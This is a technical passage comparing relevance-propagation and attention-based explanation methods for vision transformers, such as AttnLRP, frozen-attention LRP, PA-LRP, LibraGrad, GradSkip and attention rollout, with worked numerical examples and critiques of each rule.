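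Freezing the attention weights takes one call in a deep learning library. The call "detaches" the weights, so that the program computes them as usual but sends no gradient through them. Running Gradient × Input on the modified network then gives the LRP result, with no more computation than ordinary Gradient × Input. Ali and colleagues modify layer normalisation in a similar way.

Their experiments used text classifiers, molecules, and handwritten digits divided into irregular regions and fed to a graph transformer, so they provide little evidence about photographs. The original code also does not use LRP rules throughout. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that it omits the rule for the activation function in the MLP and uses plain Gradient × Input there. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so Gradient × Input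 multiplies the relevance by about 1.29, whereas LRP's identity rule would leave it unchanged. Conserving relevance in the attention layers does not correct such changes elsewhere in the network.

### Carrying relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the frozen rule ignores the softmax. Their method splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, as Chefer's normalisation does, but then propagates relevance from the attention weights back through the softmax to the logits.

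For this step they approximate the softmax near the actual logits by a linear function. Each attention weight becomes a sum of terms, one per logit, plus a constant:

$$a_j \approx \sum_i J_{ji}\, s_i + \tilde b_j, \qquad J_{ji} = \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i} = a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The relevance of each weight is then divided in proportion to these terms. Inserting the derivative into the generic rule gives

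$$R_{s_i} = s_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j} \Big)$$

The bracket is the relevance a token's weight received minus the token's attention share of the total relevance. In the example, the weights received 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0.5. Patch 1 has 75% of the attention, so its share of that total is 0.375, but its weight received only 0.3. Its logit therefore gets $1.099 \cdot (0.3 - 0.375) \approx -0.082$. The logit of patch 2 is 0, so it gets $0 \cdot (0.2 - 0.125) = 0$.

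The attention weights passed on 0.5 and the logits received −0.082. The difference went to the constants $\tilde b_j$:

| | Relevance | To logit 1 | To logit 2 | To the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Attention weight 2 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.58 |

The constants exist because a softmax does not return zero when its inputs are zero. If both logits were zero, each of the two patches would get half the attention, and the head would still produce an output. Achtibat and colleagues note that conservation holds if one counts the constant as an extra neuron with no connection to the input. That neuron corresponds to no location in the image, so its relevance does not appear in the map.

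They also mention dividing the constant equally among the inputs. In the example, this would give the logits about 0.21 and 0.29. The total would be right, but the larger share would go to the logit whose value is zero.

The relevance of the logits then passes through the query-key product, where another equal split gives −0.041 each to the class token's query and patch 1's key. Patch 1 ends up with $0.3 - 0.041 = 0.259$, patch 2 with 0.2, and the class token with −0.041, for a total of 0.418.

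The zero relevance for logit 2 is somewhat suspect. Subtracting 2 from both logits leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the rule now gives the logits relevances of about 0.068 and −0.15. The total is still −0.082, but the relevance of logit 1 has changed sign. If the shift comes from the learned bias of the keys, the rule for the linear layer that computes the keys removes its effect before it reaches the patches. A component shared by all the tokens produces the same kind of shift, but its effect does reach the patches, adding positive relevance to some and negative relevance to others that cancel in the sum. This may add noise to the map.

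### What each rule leaves out

The four rules give the following results on the example:

| Rule | Attention weights | Logits | Values | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.6, 0.4 | | 0.6, 0.4 | 2 |
| Chefer's normalisation | 0.3, 0.2 | | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |
| Frozen attention (CP-LRP) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.3, 0.2 | −0.082, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.418 |

For the first two rules, the total relevance is the sum over the attention weights and values. For AttnLRP, it is the sum over the logits and values, because the rule propagates the weights' relevance to the logits.

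Freezing the attention weights correctly measures only the effect of setting a patch's value to zero while the attention stays the same. Doing this to patch 1 lowers the output of 2.5 by 1.5, or 60%, and doing it to patch 2 lowers it by 1, or 40%. But if patch 1 is hidden from the attention altogether, patch 2 gets all of the attention and the output rises to 4. Hiding patch 2 instead lowers the output to 2. By this measure patch 1 counts against the class, even though the frozen rule gives it the larger positive share.

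AttnLRP corrects this only partly, since it still gives patch 1 more relevance (0.259) than patch 2 (0.2). The difference between the rules is clearer if the value of patch 1 is 0 instead of 2. The output is then 1, which comes entirely from patch 2, and the frozen rule gives patch 1 zero relevance. But patch 1 still receives three quarters of the attention, and hiding it would raise the output to 4. AttnLRP gives patch 1 a relevance of about −0.21 through its key. If a patch affects the result only by attracting attention, or by changing the class token's query in an earlier block, a rule must propagate relevance through the softmax to capture that effect.

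In exchange, AttnLRP loses relevance to the constants, and there is reason to think that much of that relevance belongs to the values. Shapley values average the effect of adding a factor over all the orders in which the factors can be added. Here the two factors are the logits and the values, each starting from zero. Adding the values first produces an output of 3, the plain average of 2 and 4, and adding the logits then changes it by −0.5. Adding the logits first has no effect because the values are still zero, and adding the values then produces 2.5. On average, the values contribute 2.75 and the logits −0.25, or 1.1 and −0.1 as fractions of the output.

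AttnLRP assigns −0.082 to the logits, which is close to −0.1, but it assigns only 0.5 to the values. The missing 0.6 is almost exactly the amount the constants absorbed. The equal split at the product is appropriate when both factors could be zero, but attention weights add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero. Even with uninformative logits, the values would still reach the output. This comparison takes zero logits as the starting point, and a different choice would change the figures.

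### Conservation in trained networks

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to transformers that change resolution between stages or restrict attention to windows. In an ablation that compares the two treatments of attention, the Taylor rule for the softmax retained 0.29 of the relevance and the frozen rule retained 0.82. A loss of 10% in each of 12 blocks would leave 0.28, so a moderate loss per block is enough to produce the lower figure. The frozen rule also retains less than 1 because some relevance is absorbed by learned biases and by the rule that HiLRP uses where the network turns pixels into tokens.

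On ViT-B, the Taylor rule located objects better than the frozen rule, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large. Nishankar and colleagues still made the frozen rule their default, arguing that a map that keeps 0.29 of the score no longer decomposes it. The frozen rule also extends easily to other forms of attention. It works unchanged in windowed attention, and in linear attention, which has no softmax, one can treat the normalising denominator as a constant too. In their benchmark of 13 methods, Nishankar and colleagues had regarded AttnLRP as undefined on every transformer they tested except ViT-B/16.

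Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) came to the same preference on a different network. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, they fine-tuned DINOv3-Base, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, to recognise individual western lowland gorillas. They then trained a linear classifier to predict an animal's sex from the network's internal activations, and used LRP to trace the prediction back to the pixels. They used AttnLRP's rules but held the queries and keys constant, which stops relevance from entering the softmax. They report that this conserved relevance substantially better on their network than AttnLRP's full set of rules.

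The finding is mentioned only briefly, in a description of their implementation, with no figure for either setting. It is also less independent of the HiLRP result than it looks, since both groups used LXT, the software library published with AttnLRP. Still, its direction agrees with the arithmetic, since a rule that gives half of the relevance at every value product to the softmax, where constants absorb most of it, should lose more relevance than a rule that gives the softmax none.

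Better conservation alone did not make the gorilla maps readable. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel always scores zero, and the gorillas are dark against brighter backgrounds. Nolting and colleagues therefore had to measure each pixel's value relative to the image's mean colour. After this change, relevance fell mostly on the face and on anatomical regions associated with sex. In pictures of females nursing an infant, it often fell on the infant too, which may indicate a shortcut in the classifier.

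None of this shows which rule describes the model better. The frozen rule conserves relevance at the attention head because it assigns all of it to the values, including effects that come from where the model attended. A conservation score can detect missing relevance but not this mistake. Users who want the scores in a map to add up to the class score still have good reason to prefer the frozen rule.

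### Does the position of a patch deserve relevance?

Relevance that survives the attention layers reaches the input tokens, each of which is the sum of a patch embedding and a learned position embedding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers wrongly ignore the position part. They treat each input as a pair of content and position, and split the relevance between the two. For a token $z_i = E_i + P_i$, with content $E_i$ and position $P_i$, the position receives

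$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They prove that leaving out this share violates conservation. Suppose that in one coordinate the content is 3 and the position is −2, and a relevance of 1 arrives at their sum. The content receives 3 and the position receives −2. Anyone who keeps only the content part reports 3 where the token had 1.

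For images, this matters only if the method separates the two parts. Both belong to the same patch, so their signed sum is the relevance that the token had before the split. A map with one score per patch, read at the input to the first block, already includes the relevance of position. Ali and colleagues checked conservation at this point, on embeddings that included the position. Relevance is lost when a method continues to the patch embeddings or the pixels and discards the position embeddings' share.

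Whether that loss is a fault depends on what the map should show. A learned position embedding is the same for every image, so its relevance is not evidence from the pixels, but the network may respond to the combination of content and position. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position might matter more for objects with a usual setting, such as boats on water or aeroplanes in the sky, but they do not present this as a finding.

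Their method, PA-LRP, counts position and also sets negative relevance to zero in every coordinate, separately for content and position, before adding up a patch's scores. In the example above, the patch would score 3, although its signed total is 1. When position embeddings are added at the input, this removal of negative values is the only difference between PA-LRP and an AttnLRP map read at the sum of content and position.

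Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with the same basic design as ViT. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. A good map keeps accuracy high when masking starts with the least relevant pixels and makes it fall quickly when masking starts with the most relevant. They also measured how well each map overlapped with the object's outline, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). The masking results below are for maps of the predicted class.

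| Model | Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| | PA-LRP | 50.1 | 3.6 | 55.9 |
| DeiT Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| | PA-LRP | 53.5 | 9.1 | 51.7 |
| DeiT Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 50.1 |
| | PA-LRP | 55.0 | 9.9 | 51.4 |

PA-LRP did better on all three models when masking started with the least relevant pixels, and its maps overlapped more with the objects. When masking started with the most relevant pixels, it did worse in three of six comparisons, counting maps of both the predicted and the target class. Bakish and colleagues call the margin small, at most 1.2 points, but on DeiT Tiny the area under the curve rose from 2.8 to 3.6, an increase of 28%.

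The pattern fits their description of the maps, in which relevance from position spreads over the whole object while AttnLRP highlights a few patches. A map that covers the object should overlap well with its outline and avoid marking useful patches as irrelevant, but it won't necessarily be better at finding the few patches the prediction depends on most.

The comparison cannot show that position produced the gains, because PA-LRP also changed the treatment of negative relevance. An ablation on text suggests that the aggregation matters a great deal. Bakish and colleagues tested the language model LLaMA 2-7B without the part of their method that collects positive position relevance separately from each layer. One of their faithfulness scores, for which higher is better, fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The reduced method was worse than AttnLRP on three of the four scores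 they report for this model. The image experiments lack a control that uses an AttnLRP map read at the sum of content and position, with negative values removed in the same way.

Masking is also an indirect test of the claim. It replaces a patch's pixels, but the network still adds that patch's position embedding, so the supposed contribution of position remains.

Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and add nothing to the tokens, so position influences the output only through the attention weights. Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half of the relevance that arrives at each rotated query and key. This requires a method that propagates relevance to the queries and keys, such as AttnLRP. The frozen rule gives them none, so position gets zero relevance however much it affects where the model attends.

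## Relevance through skip connections and layer normalisation

Every sub-layer of ViT-B/16 begins with a layer normalisation and ends with an addition. Relevance propagated back to the patches therefore passes through the addition before each attention or MLP computation and through the normalisation after it. The usual rule for additions conserves relevance but can produce very large shares of opposite sign. With layer normalisation, the problem is that multiplying gradients by inputs gives values that sum to zero.

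### Dividing relevance at an addition

Let $u$ be a value that the skip connection carries and $v$ the sub-layer's output at the same coordinate. The derivative of $u + v$ with respect to either term is 1, so the generic rule divides the arriving relevance $R$ in proportion to the two values:

$$R_u = \frac{u}{u+v}\,R, \qquad R_v = \frac{v}{u+v}\,R$$

This conserves the total, but nothing limits the size of the two fractions, and both grow without bound as $u + v$ approaches zero.

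Suppose a token has two coordinates, the skip connection carries $u = (5, 3)$ and the sub-layer adds $v = (-4, -2)$. The sum is $(1, 1)$, and a relevance of 1 arrives at each coordinate. If this relevance is divided in proportion to each branch's contribution, the skip connection receives $(5, 3)$ and the sub-layer receives $(-4, -2)$. The total is still $8 - 6 = 2$, but each branch's share is several times larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided.

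These shares can be correct. If the layers above add the two coordinates, the score is 2. Without the sub-layer it would be 8, and without the skip connection it would be −6, so the shares match what each branch contributed. Problems arise when a coordinate's relevance is out of proportion to its value, as in the earlier case of 6 and −5.9, where a relevance of 1 became 60 and −59. The shares can be that large even if the score is not very sensitive to the coordinate, and they then pass to the next of the network's 24 additions.

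Methods built on Gradient × Input define relevance as a value times its gradient, so relevance stays proportional to the value. In HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues leave skip connections to automatic differentiation, which copies the gradient to both branches. Multiplying each branch's gradient by its value, $u$ or $v$, gives the proportional rule without division.

Methods that do divide usually add a stabiliser. Achtibat and colleagues add a small number $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the output, to the denominator. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ in the example, far more than anyone would use, keeps the sign of every share but halves its size, so half the relevance is lost. At a realistic size, such as HiLRP's $10^{-6}$, the stabiliser does little more than prevent division by zero.

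### Chefer's normalisation loses the sign

Chefer and colleagues rescale each branch as a whole, using the formula that halves relevance at a matrix product. At an addition, the formula simplifies to

$$\bar R^u = \operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\sum R^u\Big)\,\frac{\sum R}{\left|\sum R^u\right| + \left|\sum R^v\right|}\; R^u$$

with the same expression for $v$. In the example the sums are 8 and −6, so the fraction is $2/14 = 1/7$. The skip connection's shares are multiplied by 1/7 and the sub-layer's by −1/7:

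| Rule | Skip connection | Sub-layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5, 3 | −4, −2 | 2 |
| Proportional with $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.5, 1.5 | −2, −1 | 1 |
| Chefer's normalisation | 0.71, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.29 | 2 |

The sub-layer lowered the output from 8 to 2, but it now has 43% of the relevance, with a positive sign. This follows from a property that Chefer and colleagues present as an advantage. They prove that each branch's total relevance lies between zero and the incoming total. This prevents the branch totals from exploding, but it also means that no branch's total can count against the class.

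The guarantee also doesn't limit the shares of individual coordinates. If $u = (5, -4)$ and $v = (-4, 5)$, the sums are again $(1, 1)$ and each branch's shares add up to 1, so the normalisation multiplies everything by 1. The same happens with 100 and −99, or any larger pair that sums to 1.

When a branch's shares nearly cancel, a slight change in the image can also reverse the sign of every share, because the normalisation keeps or flips their signs depending on the sign of their sum. Shares of 5 and −4.9 keep their signs. If they change slightly to 4.9 and −5, their sum turns negative, and the normalisation returns about −4.5 and 4.5. Chefer and colleagues' ablation doesn't show how much these problems matter in practice, since all three variants they compare keep the normalisation.

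### From a fixed identity matrix to a gate

Chefer's method uses these relevances to build one matrix per block, in which the skip connection appears a second time, as an identity matrix added to the attention term. Attention rollout also adds the identity matrix, but to plain attention weights. Each row of both matrices sums to 1, so rollout gives the skip connection and the attention equal weight in every block, even if the sub-layer barely changed the token. In Chefer's method, the attention term varies with the gradients and relevances, while the skip term is always the identity matrix.

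Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, replace the fixed identity with a gate computed for each image. Their method, GradSkip, records the patch tokens $O^l$ after each block $l$ and the gradient $\nabla O^l$ of the class score with respect to them. The gate and the propagation rule are

$$\beta^l = \frac{\sum \left|\nabla O^l \cdot O^l\right|}{\sum \left|\nabla O^l \cdot O^l\right| + \sum \left|\nabla O^l \cdot O^{l-1}\right|}, \qquad R^{l-1} = \beta^l\,(W^l)^\top R^l + (1-\beta^l)\,R^l$$

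where the products are elementwise, the sums run over all patches and coordinates, and $W^l$ is a weighted attention matrix whose rows sum to 1. A share $\beta^l$ of the relevance moves between patches along the attention weights, and the rest stays where it is.

Buratti and colleagues intend the first term to measure the main path, meaning what the block computed, and say that a block acting mostly as an identity will contribute little. The formula does not do this. They describe $O^l$ as the output of the block, which already includes what the skip connection carried. If a block adds nothing, $O^l$ equals $O^{l-1}$ and the gate is 0.5, the same even split as in rollout. A gate that measured the block's own contribution would use $O^l - O^{l-1}$ in the first term. With all gradients equal to 1, the two versions compare as follows:

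| Input to the block | Added by the block | Output | Published gate | Gate using the added part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 5, 3 | −4, −2 | 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the block removes most of what the skip connection contributed, and the published gate gives the block its lowest weight of the three rows. The corrected gate gives the block 0.43, the same share as Chefer's normalisation. Both methods use the size of the contributions but not their sign.

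GradSkip also weights the attention heads, which rollout simply averages. Its flow measure for head $q$ adds up attention weights multiplied by the size of the gradient at the token receiving the attention:

$$g_q = \sum_{i,j} A^q_{ij}\,\lVert \nabla O_j \rVert$$

GradSkip sets a head's flow to zero if it is below 25% of the strongest head's flow. The other measure is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, which is 0 when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a few weights make up nearly all of the total. GradSkip normalises both measures across the heads and averages them.

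For example, take two patches with gradient sizes of 3 and 1. In head A, each patch attends equally to both patches, while in head B, each attends only to patch 1. The flows for heads A and B are 4 and 6, or 0.4 and 0.6 after normalisation. Their Gini coefficients are 0 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 after normalisation, so the final head weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Head B has the higher Gini coefficient because its attention is concentrated, and the coefficient would be the same if patch 1 showed an empty corner of the image. A head that fails the flow threshold keeps its sparsity weight, so the threshold weakens heads without removing them.

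GradSkip first rescales each layer's gradients to a common size, which Buratti and colleagues say corrects imbalances in how gradients flow through a transformer. But in the published formulas, every later step uses a layer's gradients only in ratios, such as the gate or the normalised head weights. The scaling factor cancels out of these ratios, so the rescaling has no effect except through tiny stabilising constants.

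GradSkip's starting point is a more serious problem. The method takes its initial relevance from the gradients at the last block's patch tokens, but in a ViT that classifies from the class token, those gradients are all zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Buratti and colleagues report results on such networks, so their code must differ from the description. They plan to release the code after publication, and it may also define the gate differently. In their experiments, they vary the head weighting but never replace the gate with a fixed split, so their results do not show that an adaptive gate is better than an identity matrix.

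### Why the total vanishes at layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides a token's centred coordinates by their own standard deviation. Multiplying the whole token by a positive number $c$ multiplies both by $c$ and leaves the output unchanged, if one ignores the small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Differentiating this statement with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives, for every output $j$,

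$$\text{LN}_j(cx) = \text{LN}_j(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial\, \text{LN}_j(x)}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The sum on the right is the total relevance that Gradient × Input assigns to the input, and it is zero regardless of how much relevance arrived at the output.

With $x = (3, 1)$, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the output is $(1, -1)$. Suppose the score is the first output, 1. Any token whose first coordinate is larger than its second also normalises to $(1, -1)$, so small changes have no effect and both gradients are zero. Gradient × Input therefore assigns 0 to both inputs, even though the score is 1.

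In longer tokens, the individual gradients are usually nonzero and only their sum is zero. The token $(3, 3, 1, 1)$ normalises to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. If the score is again the first output, Gradient × Input assigns 1.5, −1.5, 0 and 0 to the inputs.

Ali and colleagues derive how much relevance survives when the constant $\epsilon$ is included. Simplified, their result is

$$\frac{\sum_i R(x_i)}{\sum_i R(y_i)} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}$$

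With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance remains.

Convolutional networks mostly avoided this problem because they typically use batch normalisation, which is linear at test time because it divides by constant statistics stored during training. Layer normalisation instead computes new statistics from each token.

ViT-B/16 has 25 layer normalisations, two in each block and one before the linear head. The last has no skip connection around it, so all the relevance must go through it. Inside the blocks, relevance on the skip connection bypasses the normalisation, but relevance that goes through the attention or the MLP reaches the normalisation below and sums to zero there for each token. A map with one score per patch adds up the token's coordinates, so this route contributes nothing to the patch's score at that point, and repairing only the attention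 rule cannot change this.

This failure can easily go unnoticed. Nishankar and colleagues found that timm, a widely used library of pretrained vision models, defines some normalisation layers in a way that bypasses a correction applied to the standard layer. The program still runs without an error, and the map still has a brightest point, which may well fall on the object. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation before computing a map and stops if one is uncorrected. When explaining how similar two views of an image are, it applies the same correction to cosine similarity, which also ignores the length of its inputs.

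### Freezing the standard deviation

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. The layer then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, which cancels out of the proportional rule:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of values being normalised. Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, but a vision transformer normalises across the 768 coordinates of each token. For $x = (3, 1)$, the first output becomes $x_1 - (x_1 + x_2)/2 = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$. The inputs receive relevance 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the score of 1. In code, this uses the same detaching call as freezing the attention weights.

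Nishankar and colleagues describe AttnLRP's treatment of layer normalisation as an identity rule, which has the same effect as treating the standard deviation as a constant. Dividing by a constant involves one input and one output per coordinate, so each coordinate's relevance passes through unchanged. HiLRP implements this rule by detaching the denominator, exactly as Ali and colleagues do. Subtracting the mean is a separate linear step with its own proportional split of relevance.

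Copying relevance across the entire layer, mean subtraction included, would be another matter:

| Treatment of $x = (3, 1)$, score $= y_1 = 1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation frozen | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Relevance copied across the whole layer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows both conserve relevance, but the choice between them affects whether relevance explodes at the skip connection below. The token $(0.1, -3.9)$ also normalises to $(1, -1)$. Copying gives its first coordinate, 0.1, a relevance of 1. If that coordinate is the sum of 6 and −5.9, the addition rule splits this relevance into 60 and −59. Freezing the standard deviation instead gives the coordinate a relevance of 0.025, which splits into 1.5 and about −1.5.

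Relevance propagation also needs a rule for the learned shift that follows the normalisation. If the shift adds 0.5 to the first output, the score becomes 1.5, but the frozen rule still assigns a total of 1 to the inputs. The remaining 0.5 comes from the shift, which is the same for every image.

Ali's group and Achtibat's disagree about the softmax but have little reason to disagree about normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues hold that decomposing the softmax needs a constant term, but they accept a decomposition without one for operations that return zero at zero. One such operation is RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that does not subtract the mean.

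Freezing has a drawback here, as it does in attention, because it ignores the effect a coordinate has by changing the token's scale. In the example, $x_2$ receives −0.5, which suggests that setting it to zero would raise the score. However, the score would stay at 1, because the new token $(3, 0)$ still normalises to $(1, -1)$. The frozen rule describes contributions at the token's original scale, so its predictions can fail when an intervention changes that scale.

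### LibraGrad and what it changes for Grad-CAM

The same corrections can improve methods outside the LRP family. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, apply them to the gradient itself, so that any gradient-based method can use the result. Their target is a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A function $f$ with input $x$ and biases $b$ has it if

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

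The function $2x + 1$ is complete because the contributions of its input and bias add up to its output. At $x = 3$, the input contributes 6 and the bias contributes 1, which gives the output of 7. Mehri and colleagues prove that networks of linear layers and ReLUs are complete except at points where a ReLU switches on or off, and that adding two complete functions gives another complete function. Skip connections therefore preserve completeness.

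Products and quotients do. At $x = 3$, the product $x \cdot x$ is 9, but its gradient times its input is 18. The quotient $2x/x$ is 2, but its gradient is zero. LibraGrad leaves the network's predictions alone and removes or scales some of the gradient's paths on the way back:

| Operation | LibraGrad's correction | Equivalent in LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Freeze the attention weights | Frozen-attention rule |
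| GELU | Write it as the input times a gate, and freeze the gate | Identity rule |
| Product of two branches in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient of each branch | Equal split |
| Layer normalisation | Freeze the standard deviation | Ali's rule |

Each correction thus has a counterpart in LRP, and LibraGrad's contribution is mostly to combine them and make them available to other methods. Completeness also requires counting the biases, because a corrected Gradient × Input map that omits them can still fall short of the score. With the biases included, Mehri and colleagues measured an error of 0.0 on all seven large models they tested, compared with an average of 11.0 for the same method with ordinary gradients.

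Mehri and colleagues ran an ablation of the corrections on only one model, EVA2-S, a transformer with gated MLPs. They removed the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. Leaving out the correction for layer normalisation lowered the map's score on this test from 71.7 to 49.9, while leaving out the one for attention lowered it only to 65.2. The GELU-type correction made almost no difference. Omitting both the attention and normalisation corrections gave 61.2, better than omitting normalisation alone, so the corrections interact, and applying more of them can lower the score. The attention and normalisation corrections had about equal effects on the map's overlap with the object.

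For Grad-CAM, the consequences start at the final layer normalisation, which every gradient from the class score must pass. Let $g$ be the gradient at the normalised class token $y$, $\bar g$ the mean of its coordinates, and $\sigma$ the token's standard deviation. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the gradient below the normalisation is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(g - \bar g - \frac{g \cdot y}{N}\,y\Big)$$

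Freezing $\sigma$ deletes the last term. Without biases, $g \cdot y$ equals the class score, so as the score rises, this term subtracts more from the ordinary gradient in the direction of the class token. The ordinary gradient therefore discounts the evidence that brought the token to its present state, because normalisation would cancel any further movement in that direction.

Suppose the class token $(3, 1)$ is the sum of $(3, 0)$ from one patch and $(0, 1)$ from another, and the score is again the first normalised coordinate. The ordinary gradient is zero, so any map based on it is blank. The corrected gradient is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which gives the first patch a relevance of 1.5 and the second −0.5.

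Better gradients do not fix the blank map at the last block or prevent the loss of information when Grad-CAM averages over patches. HiResCAM skips the averaging, so it can make fuller use of the correction. With LibraGrad, HiResCAM's overlap with the object rose on all seven models. For a version of Grad-CAM that combines several layers, overlap fell on two of the seven, SigLIP-L and DeiT3-H, although Mehri and colleagues call LibraGrad's improvements universal.

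## Combining heads and layers into one map for one class

When every operation has a propagation rule, LRP can propagate a class score back through all 12 blocks of ViT-B/16 and assign each patch or pixel a share of it. This pure form of LRP needs no separate step to merge heads or layers, because relevance from all of them adds up at their input tokens. It can also start from a number that involves no class labels, such as the similarity score that Nishankar and colleagues explain.

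Many popular methods stop at the attention matrices instead. They merge the 12 matrices in each block into one, then multiply the results across blocks to get a single matrix for the whole network. Such a method needs a way to weight each head and a step that makes the result specific to the chosen class.

### Attention rollout

Since the tokens in block 12 already mix content from many patches, the class token's attention to one of them says little about which part of the image mattered. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for text models, traces this mixing back to the input. In each block $b$ it averages the attention matrices over the $H$ heads, then averages the result with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the skip connection:

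$$\hat A^{(b)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^{(b,h)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(12)} \hat A^{(11)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Some papers multiply matrices of the form $I + A$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A)$. Over 12 blocks this makes every entry $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times larger, but rescaling the map removes this factor.

The class token's row in the product estimates how much of each input token ended up in the class token. Take a network with two blocks and two patches. In block 2 the class token attends only to patch 1, but in block 1 patch 1 attended only to patch 2, while the class token attended only to itself. In the order class token, patch 1, patch 2, the class token's row for block 2 is (0.5, 0.5, 0) after averaging with the identity. Rollout then gives

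$$0.5 \cdot (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 \cdot (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$$

The last block's attention alone would highlight only patch 1. Rollout scores both patches at 0.25, because half of what patch 1's token contained came from patch 2. The remaining 0.5 is the class token's own entry, which the map leaves out.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out words one at a time and compared the effect with the class token's scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and only 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. For example, it ignores the value vectors, the normalisation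 and the MLPs.

Multiplying many such matrices can also erase the differences between tokens' rows. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analyse this with the theory of stochastic matrices, which have non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1. If two tokens have the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) in every block, their entries differ by 0.6 after one block and by $0.6^{12} \approx 0.002$ after twelve. The class token's row is then almost the same as every other token's, and the map shows which tokens attract attention in general. Biccari and colleagues found that this contraction grew stronger with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. Those models process tables, so we cannot infer from this result how far the rows converge in ViT-B/16.

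Rollout also gives the same map for every class, because its formula doesn't depend on the class score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but uses rollout anyway, as a direct readout of how the network routes information to the class token. That use is reasonable, but rollout can't explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

### Weighting the attention by class

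Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradient-based attribution as a next step, and Chefer and colleagues did something close to this. They keep the product across blocks but replace the averaged attention with a matrix $M^{(b)}$ that depends on the class:

$$M^{(b)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(b,h)} \odot R^{(b,h)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \big(I + M^{(12)}\big)\big(I + M^{(11)}\big)\cdots\big(I + M^{(1)}\big)$$

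Here $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and $R$ is the relevance that LRP assigns to those weights. $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. Chefer and colleagues number the blocks from the output, so their formula begins with block 1. The LRP pass starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and uses their normalisation for products and skip connections. The map again comes from the class token's row of $C$ without its own entry, and does not use the relevance that reaches the patches themselves.

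The same group simplified the method in 2021. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the LRP relevance with the attention weights themselves and update a running matrix $R$ from the first block to the last:

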